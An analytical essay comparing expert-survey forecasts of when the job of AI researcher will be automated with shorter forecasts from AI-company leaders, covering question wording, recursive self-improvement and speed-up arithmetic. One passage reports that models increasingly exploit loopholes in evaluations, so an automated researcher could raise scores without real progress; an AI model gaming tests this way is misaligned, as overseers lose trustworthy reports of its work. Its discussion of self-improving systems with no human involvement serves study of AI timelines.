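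Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents dating FAOL could allow for wars, economic collapse or a ban on AI research. This difference can't plausibly explain the whole gap between the forecasts. In the raw answers from 2023, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. If disruption were the only difference, the chance of science escaping it would have to be 2% divided by 30%, or one in fifteen, so respondents would have to think a major disruption within 20 years more than 90% likely. Comparing medians this way is crude, but no refinement would bring that figure down to a believable level.

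The task questions also left out the assumption that science continues undisrupted, yet 33 of the 39 tasks had a 50% date within ten years. Omitting the assumption evidently does not push a forecast into the next century.

The order of the questions may matter more. Respondents who got the block about jobs answered the FAOL question only after estimating dates for the four listed jobs and for one they had named as likely to be among the last automated. Those estimates set a minimum for their FAOL answer. Someone who had just given 60 years for AI researchers and 90 for judges could hardly give 25 for all occupations. Respondents who got the HLMI question had not been asked to name a job likely to be among the last.

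The change between the 2022 and 2023 surveys fits this account. Among respondents asked to give a number of years, the waits for the job they named and for FAOL both fell by more than 30 years, which would happen if many of them based their FAOL date on the job they had just named. The evidence is weak because the confidence intervals are wide, from 5 to 59 years for the named job and from 13 to 62 for FAOL.

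This cannot explain the date for AI researchers, because respondents dated that job before they had to name a last one. But the four listed jobs appear together in one grid, so respondents dating AI researchers could see their figure for truck drivers three rows above. Someone who had given truck drivers 15 years and thought research much harder might write 60 or 100 mainly to mark the contrast. Respondents did not simply raise the number with each row, since they dated retail salesperson much earlier than surgeon, which comes before it in the grid. A better test would be to ask some respondents about AI researchers alone.

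In their preprint, Grace and colleagues suggest two more possible explanations, based on testing the questions on people. Respondents may think of physical work when they read about occupations but not when they read about tasks. They may also take FAOL to mean that employers have adopted the machines, although they are instructed to consider only feasibility.

Physical work could well delay the full automation of labor (FAOL), since many occupations require it, but it doesn't explain the late forecast for AI researchers well, because they mostly work at a computer. Respondents expected surgeons, whose job depends on skilled hands, to be automated earlier than AI researchers. They also expected machines to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new house by 2040, before high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and well before the automation of AI research.

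Even people who study forecasts can easily confuse feasibility with adoption. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) write that the FAOL estimate requires economic deployment as well as capability, although the survey told respondents to ignore deployment. Language models did most of the drafting and human researchers checked it, but the mistake remained. A survey respondent with about a quarter of an hour for the whole questionnaire could easily make the same mistake, despite a reminder in the question about the last job.

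Adoption may explain some of the gap between the HLMI and FAOL forecasts, but it does not explain why respondents put AI researchers after surgeons. Hospitals have to satisfy regulators, insurers and nervous patients, while an AI laboratory can use a new system as soon as it works, so respondents who were thinking of adoption should have put surgeons last of the four occupations.

A job also includes duties that people forget when they think of it as a list of tasks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence for policymakers, gives two examples from AI research. Researchers have to manage ambiguous goals, and it takes them a long time to learn whether a change to an algorithm has improved a model. Neither difficulty features much in the survey's three machine-learning tasks. The fine-tuning task comes with a benchmark chosen in advance, the replication task has a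 published result to aim at, and the study task starts from a given question.

Respondents asked about "AI researcher" probably remember the months when nobody knew whether a project was working, while those asked about "every task" may think of tasks that could be written down and handed to a machine. This seems the most likely explanation for the late AI-researcher date, since it could apply even to a job with little physical work and few barriers to adoption. The two forecasts are still inconsistent, because managing an ambiguous goal is also a task. If the explanation is right, respondents who forecast HLMI left out some of the hardest tasks.

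### The last few percent

In the summer of 2018, between the first two ESPAI rounds, Gruetzemacher and colleagues approached randomly chosen people at three AI conferences, two large general ones and one devoted to human-level AI. The survey, which 164 people completed, asked about automation as a percentage of human tasks, defined as all the distinct tasks that people are currently paid to do. The researchers explained that jobs consist of such tasks, so an AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks without replacing the lawyer.

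The median respondent thought machines could already do 21.5% of these tasks and expected the share to be 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Respondents also estimated when AI systems could collectively do each of three larger shares of human tasks at least as well as a typical person. The table shows the median number of years until each share had a 50% chance of being reached.

| Share of human tasks | Years from 2018 |
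|---|---|
| 50% | 10 |
| 90% | 25 |
| 99% | 50 |

Respondents thus expected the step from 90% to 99% to take another 25 years, as long as the first 90%. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also counted any answer above 5,000 years as "never". By that rule, 15 respondents said "never" for 99% of tasks, compared with 6 for 90% and 5 for 50%.

The dates roughly follow a rule in which the share of tasks left to people falls to a tenth of its previous level about every 25 years. The step from 50% to 90% of tasks automated fits this pace fairly well. If the rule continued, machines would reach 99.9% of tasks after about 75 years and 99.99% after about 100. The 2016 survey put FAOL 120 years away, and someone who takes "all" literally could reach a similar date without confusing feasibility with adoption. The rule only illustrates that reasoning, however, and nobody in the 2018 survey gave a date for anything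 beyond 99%.

The comparison casts more doubt on the HLMI forecast. In 2016, respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. In 2018, respondents expected machines to take 50 years to do 99% of tasks as well as a typical person, with no condition on cost. The 2016 forecast was shorter even though its milestone was stricter. The samples were different and small, but attendees of the human-level AI conference, about a quarter of the 2018 sample, gave earlier dates than the others, so the 2018 forecast would probably have been longer without them. Many respondents seem to have read "every task" as a general level of ability without considering the last tasks, which are the hardest to automate.

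Asking about rising percentages may have pushed the answers later. Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked about 50%, then 90%, then 99%, on successive pages, so each answer set a minimum for the next, much as the answer about the named job does for FAOL. Part of the 25-year gap between the 90% and 99% forecasts could come from respondents spacing out their answers.

### What the gap implies for AI researchers

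If machines can do every task, they can do the job of an AI researcher, so the 50% date for that job cannot be later than the date for HLMI. Anyone who accepts 2047 for HLMI has to give AI researchers at least an even chance of being fully automatable by 2047, and by 2042 on the figures from the 2024 survey. It is equally consistent to expect the job to last into the second half of the century, but then the date for HLMI has to be later too.

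Two findings favour keeping the earlier date. In another part of the 2023 survey, respondents estimated how far their area of AI had progressed towards human-level ability at the tasks it studies since they began working in it. Grace and colleagues extended that progress at a constant rate and got a median of 19 years, close to the 24 for HLMI and far from the 93 for FAOL. They also compared their results with other judgment-based forecasts, whose midpoints were between 2039 and 2060. The HLMI forecast falls within that range, while the FAOL forecast is much later. Both findings share the same problem, however, because the respondents were again thinking about tasks, and the other forecasts mostly concern general or transformative AI, which can also suggest a level of ability more than a list of jobs.

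The case for the later date is that questions about particular jobs make people think harder. Respondents who have to picture an AI researcher at work, and then search for the occupation that will be automated last, consider obstacles that the HLMI question does not prompt them to consider. On this view, the job forecasts are more careful and the HLMI forecast is too early. But the same search may lead people to overrate obstacles, and the survey provides no way to distinguish careful thought from exaggeration.

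Adamczewski's pooled date of 2073 avoids choosing between the two answers. Pooling is sensible when two answers address the same question and neither is known to be better, but it does not produce a date for AI researchers, because there is no HLMI-style question about that job to pool with the existing one.

The inconsistency casts less doubt on the order of the jobs. Respondents who were asked about jobs expected truck drivers and retail salespeople to be automated in the 2030s, before HLMI, so asking about a job does not by itself produce a distant date. Something about AI research made them answer differently, and a general dislike of the word "occupation" would not fully explain it. It is far less certain how much later AI research will be automated than the other three jobs, because the grid may have exaggerated the gap.

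Comparing lab insiders' forecasts with the survey requires knowing which milestone the insiders mean. A system that takes a research question from a person and returns a publishable study is close to the task that respondents dated to 2042. An insider who expects such a system in 2028 disagrees with the survey by 14 years. The same prediction would appear at least 25 years too early if compared with the survey's date for the whole job, but part of that difference would come from comparing two different events.

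## Reasons to expect AI research to be automated late or early

Question wording explains part of the late date for AI researchers, but not why ESPAI respondents put the job after surgery. They may have had good reasons, but the questions about jobs asked for numbers rather than explanations. Many such reasons appear in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, for which Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at companies that train the most capable models, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other firms and nonprofits. Some were invited because they had published on AI systems that improve AI, and others because an earlier participant recommended them, so the interviews are useful for finding arguments but a poor guide to how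 many researchers hold them.

### Having ideas and judging them

Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected the first to be harder to automate. If they are right, machines could do the work that takes up most of an AI researcher's week without replacing the researcher, because someone would still have to decide what to work on.

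One professor said that much of AI research needs no deep ideas. He expected AI systems to search through the enormous number of choices that affect a model's training and use, keep whatever improves performance, and repeat. He saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work in this way. A PhD student in the same interviews disagreed, arguing that current language models would not produce ideas that change the direction of the field.

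How far search can replace good ideas depends on how much compute each experiment takes. Suppose that one idea in a hundred improves a model. A lab that tries everything runs a hundred experiments per success, while a researcher who can reject nine-tenths of the bad ideas without testing them needs about eleven. That skill matters much more when each experiment ties up thousands of chips than when experiments take almost no compute.

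Two participants thought the hard part was recognizing good ideas, since AI systems can already generate plenty of ideas. The PhD student said that most research ideas are mediocre and a few matter enormously, whereas models tend to learn what is typical of their data. But the student also said that experts with decades of experience struggle to pick out the important ideas. This weakens the argument, because a job is fully automatable once machines do it better than people, and people are easier to beat at tasks they do badly. Training may be the harder problem, because machines have to learn good judgment from examples, and there are very few examples of the most important breakthroughs.

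### Slow, expensive and hard-to-score research

A new training method may help a small model and do nothing for a large one, and finding out can take a long time. This slows research, but a machine waits no longer for a result than a person does, so the delay makes automation harder only by leaving machines fewer results to learn from. Results also take longer in other sciences. The PhD student pointed out that confirming a new drug takes months or years of laboratory work, so in this respect AI research should be easier to automate than biology or chemistry.

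Participants mentioned limits on computing power in 11 interviews. Like delay, scarce computing power slows research without reserving the job for people. It could still keep people in the job through the cost condition, because machine researchers run on the same kind of chips as the experiments they design, and if chips were scarce enough, a human researcher might be cheaper. One former lab employee thought the opposite, suggesting that $100,000 of computing power might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. His figures were illustrative, not measured, but at anything like that ratio the cost condition would not keep people in the job for long.

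The remaining argument for a late date is that no automatic score shows whether a research question was worth asking, and developers need such a score to train a system by trial and error. A researcher at one of the leading companies replied that models can increasingly provide the score themselves. He said the threshold is whether a model can evaluate and rank its own answers, and that until recently models could not. He expected human time to stop being a major constraint on progress once they can.

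ESPAI respondents don't seem to have based their dates on how easily a task's output can be scored. Grace and colleagues note that respondents expected AI to write a bestselling novel about 20 years before it could produce publishable mathematical theorems. Yet a computer can check a formal proof, while no program can confirm that a novel will be a bestseller before readers buy it.

### Digital work that its owners want to automate

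AI researchers do nearly all their work on computers, so replacing them does not require a robot. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (Walsh, 2017) lists three barriers to automation that the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne proposed in a 2013 study of American jobs: complex perception or manipulation, creativity, and social intelligence. Surgery clearly faces the first and shop work the last. The main barrier for AI research is creativity, though people who lead teams also need some social intelligence. Judging only by the number of barriers, AI research should not be automated long after surgery. But barriers differ in difficulty, and a single hard one can delay automation for longer than two easier ones.

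AI researchers can also check much of their work by running their code or testing whether a modified model scores higher. Seventeen participants in the study by Field and colleagues described a similar path, in which AI systems first help with programming, then handle parts of a project alone, and finally do research. One lab researcher said that a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good at ML R&D". Whether such a model could do the rest of ML R&D is still disputed, though, since writing code is part of the execution that most participants already expected to be easier.

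Automatic scores can also mislead. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now exploit loopholes in evaluations more often. An automated researcher could raise a test score this way without discovering anything, and a person might still be needed to catch the error.

AI companies also understand AI research better than any other job they might automate. One lab researcher told Field and colleagues that the labs have far less expertise in every field other than AI. These companies already employ the researchers whose work they want to automate and can try each new system on their own experiments, whereas a company that wants to automate surgery first has to find surgeons, hospitals and patients.

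Companies also have a strong motive to automate AI research, because researchers are expensive and faster research helps a company stay ahead of its competitors. One professor expected that once people became the bottleneck, companies would try to remove them by all means. This motive attracts money and talent, but those don't guarantee success. Driverless trucks have had plenty of both, yet ESPAI respondents moved their forecast for automating truck driving to a later date.

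Most of these considerations don't address the main disagreement, which is over judgment, specifically whether machines can learn to pick promising ideas or can do research without that ability. Slow experiments and scarce computing power limit the pace of research more than who can do it. Few participants doubted that being digital and easy to check makes execution easier to automate. Participants at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles.

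### The argument from order

Some arguments about when AI research will be automated are based on how it relates to other jobs, not on the details of the work. One is that AI research must be automated last, because a machine that can do it can do everything. Another is that it must be automated before many other jobs, because once machines do AI research, they will quickly learn to do the rest.

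Taken literally, the claim that AI research will be automated last needs a very strong premise, that the job requires every ability any other job requires. This is false of people, who can be good AI researchers without being able to remove an appendix. A defender might answer that a machine researcher could build another machine that can. But the surgeon's job is not fully automatable until that second machine exists, so AI research comes exactly last only if building it takes no time. The argument therefore depends on how quickly automated research produces new abilities, as does the opposing argument.

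A weaker premise, that AI research requires a broad range of abilities, is more plausible. One startup founder told Field and colleagues that current models are "spiky", excellent at mathematics but much weaker at creative writing, for example. He thought that systems with more even abilities would be better able to improve themselves, because they would not get stuck on tasks they did badly. If AI research does require such breadth, many other office jobs would become automatable at about the same time or earlier, though manual jobs could still come later.

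The argument that AI research will be automated earlier needs three premises. First, machines can do AI research while they still cannot do many other jobs. Second, automated research makes AI progress much faster. Third, faster AI progress removes whatever holds up the remaining jobs, including any need for better robots or for trials on patients. Together, these premises put AI research early in the order of jobs automated, but not many years before full automation of labor (FAOL). If the remaining jobs follow within five years, the date for AI researchers must be within five years of the date for FAOL.

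Neither argument therefore gives a calendar date. If automating AI research greatly sped up progress, the dates for automated AI research and FAOL would be closer together, but a forecaster could close the gap by moving FAOL earlier or AI research later.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Suppose that when machines master AI research, the remaining jobs are still 50 years away at the pace of human researchers. If machine researchers make progress s times faster, the wait shrinks to 50/s years. A simple formula for s is

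s = 1 / (w + (1 − w)/k)

where w is the share of research time that goes on waiting for experiments and k is how many times faster machines do everything else. Even if k is enormous, s cannot exceed 1/w.

| Share of time spent waiting | Largest possible speed-up | Wait for the remaining jobs |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 25 years |
| 25% | 4 times | 12.5 years |
| 10% | 10 times | 5 years |
| 5% | 20 times | 2.5 years |

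A tenfold speed-up is therefore possible only if waiting takes up no more than a tenth of the time, however fast the machines work. Limits on computing power thus matter more for the feedback than for whether machines can do the job. The formula underestimates the speed-up if machine researchers find experiments that need less computing power or run more of them at once. For surgery, it overestimates the speed-up because building and testing robots adds delays outside AI research.

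AI Impacts asked ESPAI respondents how much less progress AI would have made over the previous decade with only half as much of each of five inputs: researcher effort, falling computing costs, work on training data, funding, and progress in algorithms. Grace and colleagues found that respondents attributed the largest loss to a smaller fall in computing costs. Automating AI research multiplies researcher effort directly but makes chips cheaper only indirectly, so this suggests weaker feedback from automated research to further AI progress. The evidence is thin, both because halving the number of researchers is very different from adding a million machine researchers and because an unexpected number of respondents answered 0% or 100%, which Grace and colleagues take as a sign that some misunderstood the question.

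In recursive self-improvement, each generation of AI systems builds a better one, whereas the formula treats the speed-up as a single jump. The pace of progress then depends heavily on whether each improvement comes more easily than the last. Suppose the systems' research ability doubles in the first year, and each further doubling takes r times as long as the one before. Ten doublings take about 4.5 years if r is 0.8, 10 years if r is 1, and 33 years if r is 1.25.

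Field and colleagues trace the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1966. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky later defined it by the return on cognitive investment, meaning how much further a system improves as a result of the thinking it puts into improving itself. The AI researcher François Chollet has argued that diminishing returns and other constraints would prevent an intelligence explosion. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow down, stay steady or accelerate dramatically before 2030, and that AI systems that speed up AI research could cause the acceleration.

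### What ESPAI respondents expected from the feedback

AI Impacts asked respondents in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how likely the argument for strong feedback was to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and that within five years this loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster. The median answer in all three surveys was "even chance", an option covering 41% to 60%.

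Two further questions asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The table gives the median answers.

| Outcome | 2016 | 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster global technological progress, 2 years after HLMI | 20% | 20% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 80% | 80% |
| AI vastly better than humans in all professions, 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% |
| The same, 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% |

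The 10% is compatible with "even chance" because the argument allows the loop up to five years to make progress ten times faster, so after two years it may have had little effect. "Vastly better" is also a higher bar than "better". After 30 years, a loop that had reached tenfold speed by year five would have produced about 250 years of progress at the old pace. Someone who gave the argument an even chance should therefore give "vastly better" at least about 50% by then, as the median respondent did. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought it a substantial possibility.

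These answers are harder to reconcile with the dates for jobs. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Europe put FAOL 51 years after the automation of AI research, and those who had studied in North America put it 45 years after. If there were an even chance that automated research would make progress ten times faster within five years, the gap would often be much shorter. The long gaps make sense if respondents thought that the remaining jobs would otherwise take centuries to automate, or that robots and other physical obstacles would cancel out most of the acceleration. A simpler possibility is that they didn't account for the acceleration when they estimated dates for jobs, though the published medians cannot show how individuals reasoned.

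When respondents expect AI researchers to be automated is a separate question from how much they think that automation would speed up AI progress. They could believe in a strong effect and still expect it to begin late, because judging ideas is hard. But even a belief in a weak effect would not explain why they date the job's automation after high-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

Playtech's Romanian article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a newer poll, in which the news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about recursive self-improvement in October 2026. In recursive self-improvement, a system helps create a better version of itself, which continues the process with little human involvement. About 26% said that such systems already existed, another 21% expected them within two years, and only 3% said they would never exist. The sample is small, and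 many of those who answered "already" probably counted AI systems that merely help human researchers.

The same people gave almost identical answers about artificial general intelligence, which the poll defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said it already existed and 24% expected it within two years. As a group, they expected self-improving AI at about the same time as general AI. That fits the view that AI research needs broad ability, at least for intellectual work.

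### Whether AI researchers exempt their own job

AI researchers may place their own job late because people find it easier to imagine a machine doing someone else's work. They know the difficulties of AI research firsthand but see surgery only from outside. They could therefore judge AI research correctly and still get the order wrong by underestimating how hard surgery is to automate.

Neither ESPAI nor Walsh's survey tests this explanation on AI researchers, so both offer only indirect evidence. In January and February 2017, Walsh asked 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics experts and several hundred readers of the news site *The Conversation* which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades. The AI experts named 31.1 on average, the robotics experts 29.0 and the readers 36.5. He also asked when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least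 as well as a typical person. The median date given for a 50% chance was 2061 among AI experts, 2065 among robotics experts and 2039 among readers.

Experts were more cautious than outsiders about occupations in general, so AI researchers could give their own job a late date without being especially attached to it. But general caution does not explain why they put it after the other three jobs.

Walsh's comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the readers reached the survey through an article about a computer beating poker champions that also introduced Frey and Osborne's work on jobs at risk. The median reader marked 37 occupations as at risk, the same number as Frey and Osborne's panel. The article may also have attracted people who expected rapid progress, or made others more likely to expect it.

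The interviews by Field and colleagues suggest that not all AI researchers exempt their own work from automation. Most participants could describe how machines might take over their work, and concern about people losing their jobs or their relevance came up in six interviews. One professor expected companies to need fewer researchers and said, "You become irrelevant." But Field and colleagues often chose people because they had thought about automated AI research, and such people may be less prone to this bias than ESPAI respondents.

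AI Impacts could cheaply test whether respondents exempt their own jobs by asking surgeons, truck drivers and salespeople, as well as AI researchers, when each of its four occupations will be automated. If every group put its own job last, the ranking would reflect who was asked more than how hard the work is to automate. If surgeons also put AI researchers last, that would be evidence against such a bias, although surgeons know much less about what AI research involves.

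## Shorter forecasts from inside the AI companies

Several people who lead AI research or run major AI companies expect machines to do most or all of that research within a few years. Some give a month or a percentage, while others write only of the near future. They also predict different events, from a system that does research under supervision to a model that builds its successor with nobody involved.

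### OpenAI's target of March 2028

OpenAI has the most specific date. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, presented the company's plan in a livestream on 28 October 2025. Harvey (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* that the company was working towards an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by 2028. Harvey explained the latter as a system that can handle entire research projects autonomously. The Information attributed the dates to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and described the later goal more loosely, as systems that can do "more advanced AI research" by March 2028.

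OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) is worded more cautiously than Harvey's headline. The company aims to build an "automated AI researcher that can work under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. It reports "strong progress" towards having one by March 2028 and says that, by its own measurements, it has already reached the intern goal.

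OpenAI's date is for a system working "under human supervision," so people could still choose the questions, throw out weak results and decide which ideas go into the next model. OpenAI does not specify how much supervision would remain. A system could need one decision a month or an hour of guidance a day and still fit the description, but in either case it would fail the "unaided" condition in ESPAI.

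March 2028 is also a target with no probability attached, and companies can set ambitious dates to focus their staff, so it would be a mistake to read it as the date by which OpenAI sees a 50% chance of success. Missing the target wouldn't prove that the system was out of reach, because OpenAI writes that it will slow or stop development if it finds the safety risk unacceptable.

### Jack Clark's 30% and 60%

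In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research and development (R&D) with no human involvement at about 60% by the end of 2028 in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). He gave 30% for 2027 and did not expect it in 2026. He defines the milestone as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". Like the ESPAI respondents, he is therefore forecasting when such a system will be possible, not when a company will decide to use it.

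His two numbers put the 50% date in the second half of 2028. They also imply that if the event doesn't happen by the end of 2027, the chance of it happening in 2028 is 30/70, or about 43%. Clark does not seem to expect the chance to stay at 43% a year, which would bring the total to 77% by the end of 2029. He writes that a miss by the end of 2028 would reveal a "fundamental deficiency" in current methods that people would need new inventions to fix. The remaining 40% of his forecast, for which he gives no date, could therefore stretch far into the future.

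Clark thinks AI advances mostly when researchers enlarge a system that works, fix what breaks and enlarge it again. New ideas such as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, come only occasionally, and most of the work between them is engineering. AI systems already do much of this engineering and can carry out longer and longer sequences of it. Clark concludes that they could probably advance the field even without much creativity, though more slowly than if they had original ideas.

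That is a direct answer to the objection, common among the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, that machines lack good research ideas. Clark himself is not fully convinced, and he gives the need for creativity as his reason for not expecting the event in 2027. He sees a weak sign against his view in the lack of any comparably impressive flash of machine insight in the ten years since Move 37, the unexpected move with which the program AlphaGo surprised Go experts in 2016. He also thinks a small model may train its successor before a frontier model does, since frontier models cost far more and require the work of many people.

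Clark says he relied mainly on public papers and products. Outsiders can therefore examine most of his evidence, and anyone who rejects his forecast has to dispute his interpretation of that evidence.

### Essays that give no date

Pachocki (2026) makes a stronger claim about the direction of progress but is less specific about timing. On 6 September 2026, he wrote in *An Alien Mind* that internal results gave him a "strong expectation" that AI could keep advancing at its recent pace until it reached recursive self-improvement. If development continues on its present path, he expects the systems of "the next few years" to "increasingly" drive their own development. He gives no year or percentage, and "increasingly" could describe a rise from a quarter of the work to a half.

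He also argues that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them. Someone who holds this view has little reason to wait until AI can perform the last few duties of an AI researcher before announcing a great change, whereas an ESPAI respondent has to wait for them. Pachocki admits that current training methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others, which suggests that the last duties to be automated would be the ones that are hard to measure.

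In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. He called this recursive self-improvement and said it was "starting to happen" across the industry. He wanted to slow the pace and thought that even an extra year or two before models reach "critical levels of capability" could greatly reduce the danger. This suggests he expects models to reach those levels fairly soon, but reaching them is not the same as automating the AI researcher.

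In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent *full* recursive self-improvement in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile but detailed account of the essay, reports that he means a model building its successor with no human involvement, and that he thinks present systems cannot do this but may be able to in the near future. This is consistent with his September statement that recursive self-improvement had begun, but a reader who missed the word "full" could easily think he had changed his mind. Freedom Bunker also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement, a claim that fits the weaker sense of the term at most.

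The insiders' dates depend partly on whether anyone slows down. Anthropic has promised not to use a newly trained frontier model for research on more capable models during the first 14 days, a pledge that Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers absurdly small. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Anthropic's models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a dangerous level of ability. Over six generations, the voluntary wait would add up to 12 weeks and the wait Amodei proposes to between 12 and 18 months, or less if companies continued their research with older models in the meantime. A delay of that size could move a forecast of 2028 to 2029 or 2030, which is still far earlier than the survey's date for AI researchers.

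### Projects that take months, and progress that takes weeks

Some researchers outside the AI companies evidently take rapid automation seriously too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a working paper released on 28 September 2026, has 22 authors, including Pachocki and Clark. Most of the listed affiliations are universities and policy institutes. Only Pachocki, Clark and the economist Anton Korinek list OpenAI or Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz lists Microsoft. The other authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto, three of the best-known academics in the field.

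Exame's *Ritmo de evolução da IA pode se tornar incontrolável nos próximos anos* (2026) describes a report whose authors think AI is on course to automate most, and possibly all, of its own research within a few years. They cite projections, based on extending past trends, that AI systems could carry out research projects lasting months by mid-2028, but they do not offer this as an agreed 50% date. According to Diario TI's *Un informe analiza los riesgos de que la IA acelere su propio desarrollo*, they call the evidence preliminary, mixed and in some cases indirect, and do not regard an intelligence explosion as inevitable.

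They also estimate, according to Exame, that progress could afterwards become ten times faster in about a year and a half if nothing got in the way. A year's worth of research would then take about five weeks. One obstacle they name is that training a large model takes three months or more. If a year of research at today's pace includes a single three-month run that no one can shorten, waiting takes up a quarter of the time. By the formula given earlier for the effect of machine researchers, progress can then become at most four times faster. To reach ten times, the machines would have to learn more from each run or use shorter ones.

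A pilot forecast cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* covered a milder acceleration, in which six years of AI progress would happen in two. AI forecasting experts gave it a 20% chance, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, gave it 8%. Both groups thought this threefold acceleration unlikely, although the same formula would allow it even if waiting took up a third of the time. Their forecasts are compatible with Clark's 60%, because a model could build its successor without doing so any faster than people would. They are a reason to treat automated research and explosive progress as separate predictions.

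Forecasters outside the companies moved towards earlier dates again in November 2026. The latest update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All" (cited in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, 2026). In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz disagrees with the group and puts the chance that an AI system able to fully automate AI R&D will arrive in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", which implies that the group puts it at 50% or higher. If nobody slows down, he would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to such a system by the end of 2028. He also reports that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

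### The definitions side by side

Under the survey's definition, a job is automatable when unaided machines can do it "better and more cheaply than human workers". The table compares this test with the milestones used by the insiders and the outside forecasters.

| Source and milestone | Duties covered | Human direction that remains | Does cost count? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI: AI researcher fully automatable | The whole occupation, done better than people do it | None | Yes | 50% date after 2053 and before 2116 (2023 round) |
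| OpenAI: automated AI researcher | Research that advances deep learning and alignment | Supervision, amount unspecified | Not mentioned | Target of March 2028 |
| Clark: no-human-involved AI R&D | Everything needed to train a successor | None | Not mentioned | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Amodei: full recursive self-improvement | Everything needed to build a successor | None | Not mentioned | Perhaps the near future |
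| Pachocki: systems increasingly drive their own development | A growing share of AI development | Unspecified; he wants people to stay involved | Not mentioned | The next few years |
| Chan and colleagues: months-long projects | Long research projects, not necessarily the whole job | Unclear | Unclear | Mid-2028 in projections they cite |
| AI Futures Project, as Mowshowitz describes it: full automation of AI R&D | All AI research and development | None | Unclear | At least an even chance in 2027, by implication |

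OpenAI's milestone differs most clearly from the survey's. A supervised AI system that researches questions chosen by people could appear on schedule while every human researcher was still needed. This milestone is closer to the survey task of running a study and writing the paper, which respondents forecast for 2042.

Clark's and Amodei's milestones allow no human involvement, which makes them look at least as demanding as the survey's. In one respect they are more demanding, because training a frontier model also takes programmers, data specialists and the engineers who keep the chips running. But neither requires the machine to be better than human researchers. If a model trained a slightly improved successor, with no help, by repeating known methods on more computing power, Clark's milestone would be met. If a human team could have found a method that doubled the improvement, though,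 the job of AI researcher would still not be fully automatable by the survey's definition, and the company would have a good reason to keep its staff.

The survey's condition that machines cost less than people might matter little. Companies that automated research to save money would meet it anyway. But a company racing its competitors might pay more for machine researchers than for people if the machines worked faster. The insiders' date would then come first and the survey's would follow when prices fell, though that wait alone would probably not add decades.

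Sharper definitions can miss what people care about. A nonprofit forecasting researcher told Field and colleagues that the more concrete a regulatory threshold is, the less it corresponds to the danger behind it. Forecasts involve a similar trade-off. "A model trains its successor" is reasonably easy to check, but a tiny demonstration could satisfy it. "Better than human workers" is closer to the outcome that would matter to an AI researcher, but two observers might disagree for years about whether it had come true.

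### How much of the gap is about the date

Clark's 50% date is about 2028, while the 2023 survey put the automation of AI researchers between 2053 and 2116, a gap of 25 to 88 years. Part of the gap exists because the two forecasts are for different events, and the survey's milestones help show how large that part is.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) includes the ability to train another AI model, so respondents who gave HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 should, to be consistent, give Clark's event at least an even chance by then. At most 19 years of the gap is therefore disagreement about when that event will happen. The other 6 to 69 years come from the job question's stricter requirements and from the survey's unexplained pattern of later dates for jobs than for tasks. With the 2024 survey's HLMI date of 2042, the disagreement about Clark's event shrinks to at most 14 years.

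OpenAI's target also falls 14 years before the date for the study-and-paper task. The agreement is partly luck, because OpenAI's date is a target and the survey task has its own peculiarities. Still, both comparisons suggest that people in the companies and survey respondents differ by roughly a decade or two about comparable events, and that the differences of half a century or more come from the question about jobs.

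These limits depend on the HLMI answers. Someone who trusts the job answers more will think respondents dated HLMI too early, and could then find a larger disagreement about Clark's event. His event would still be easier to achieve than the survey's, because his machine does not have to outperform people.

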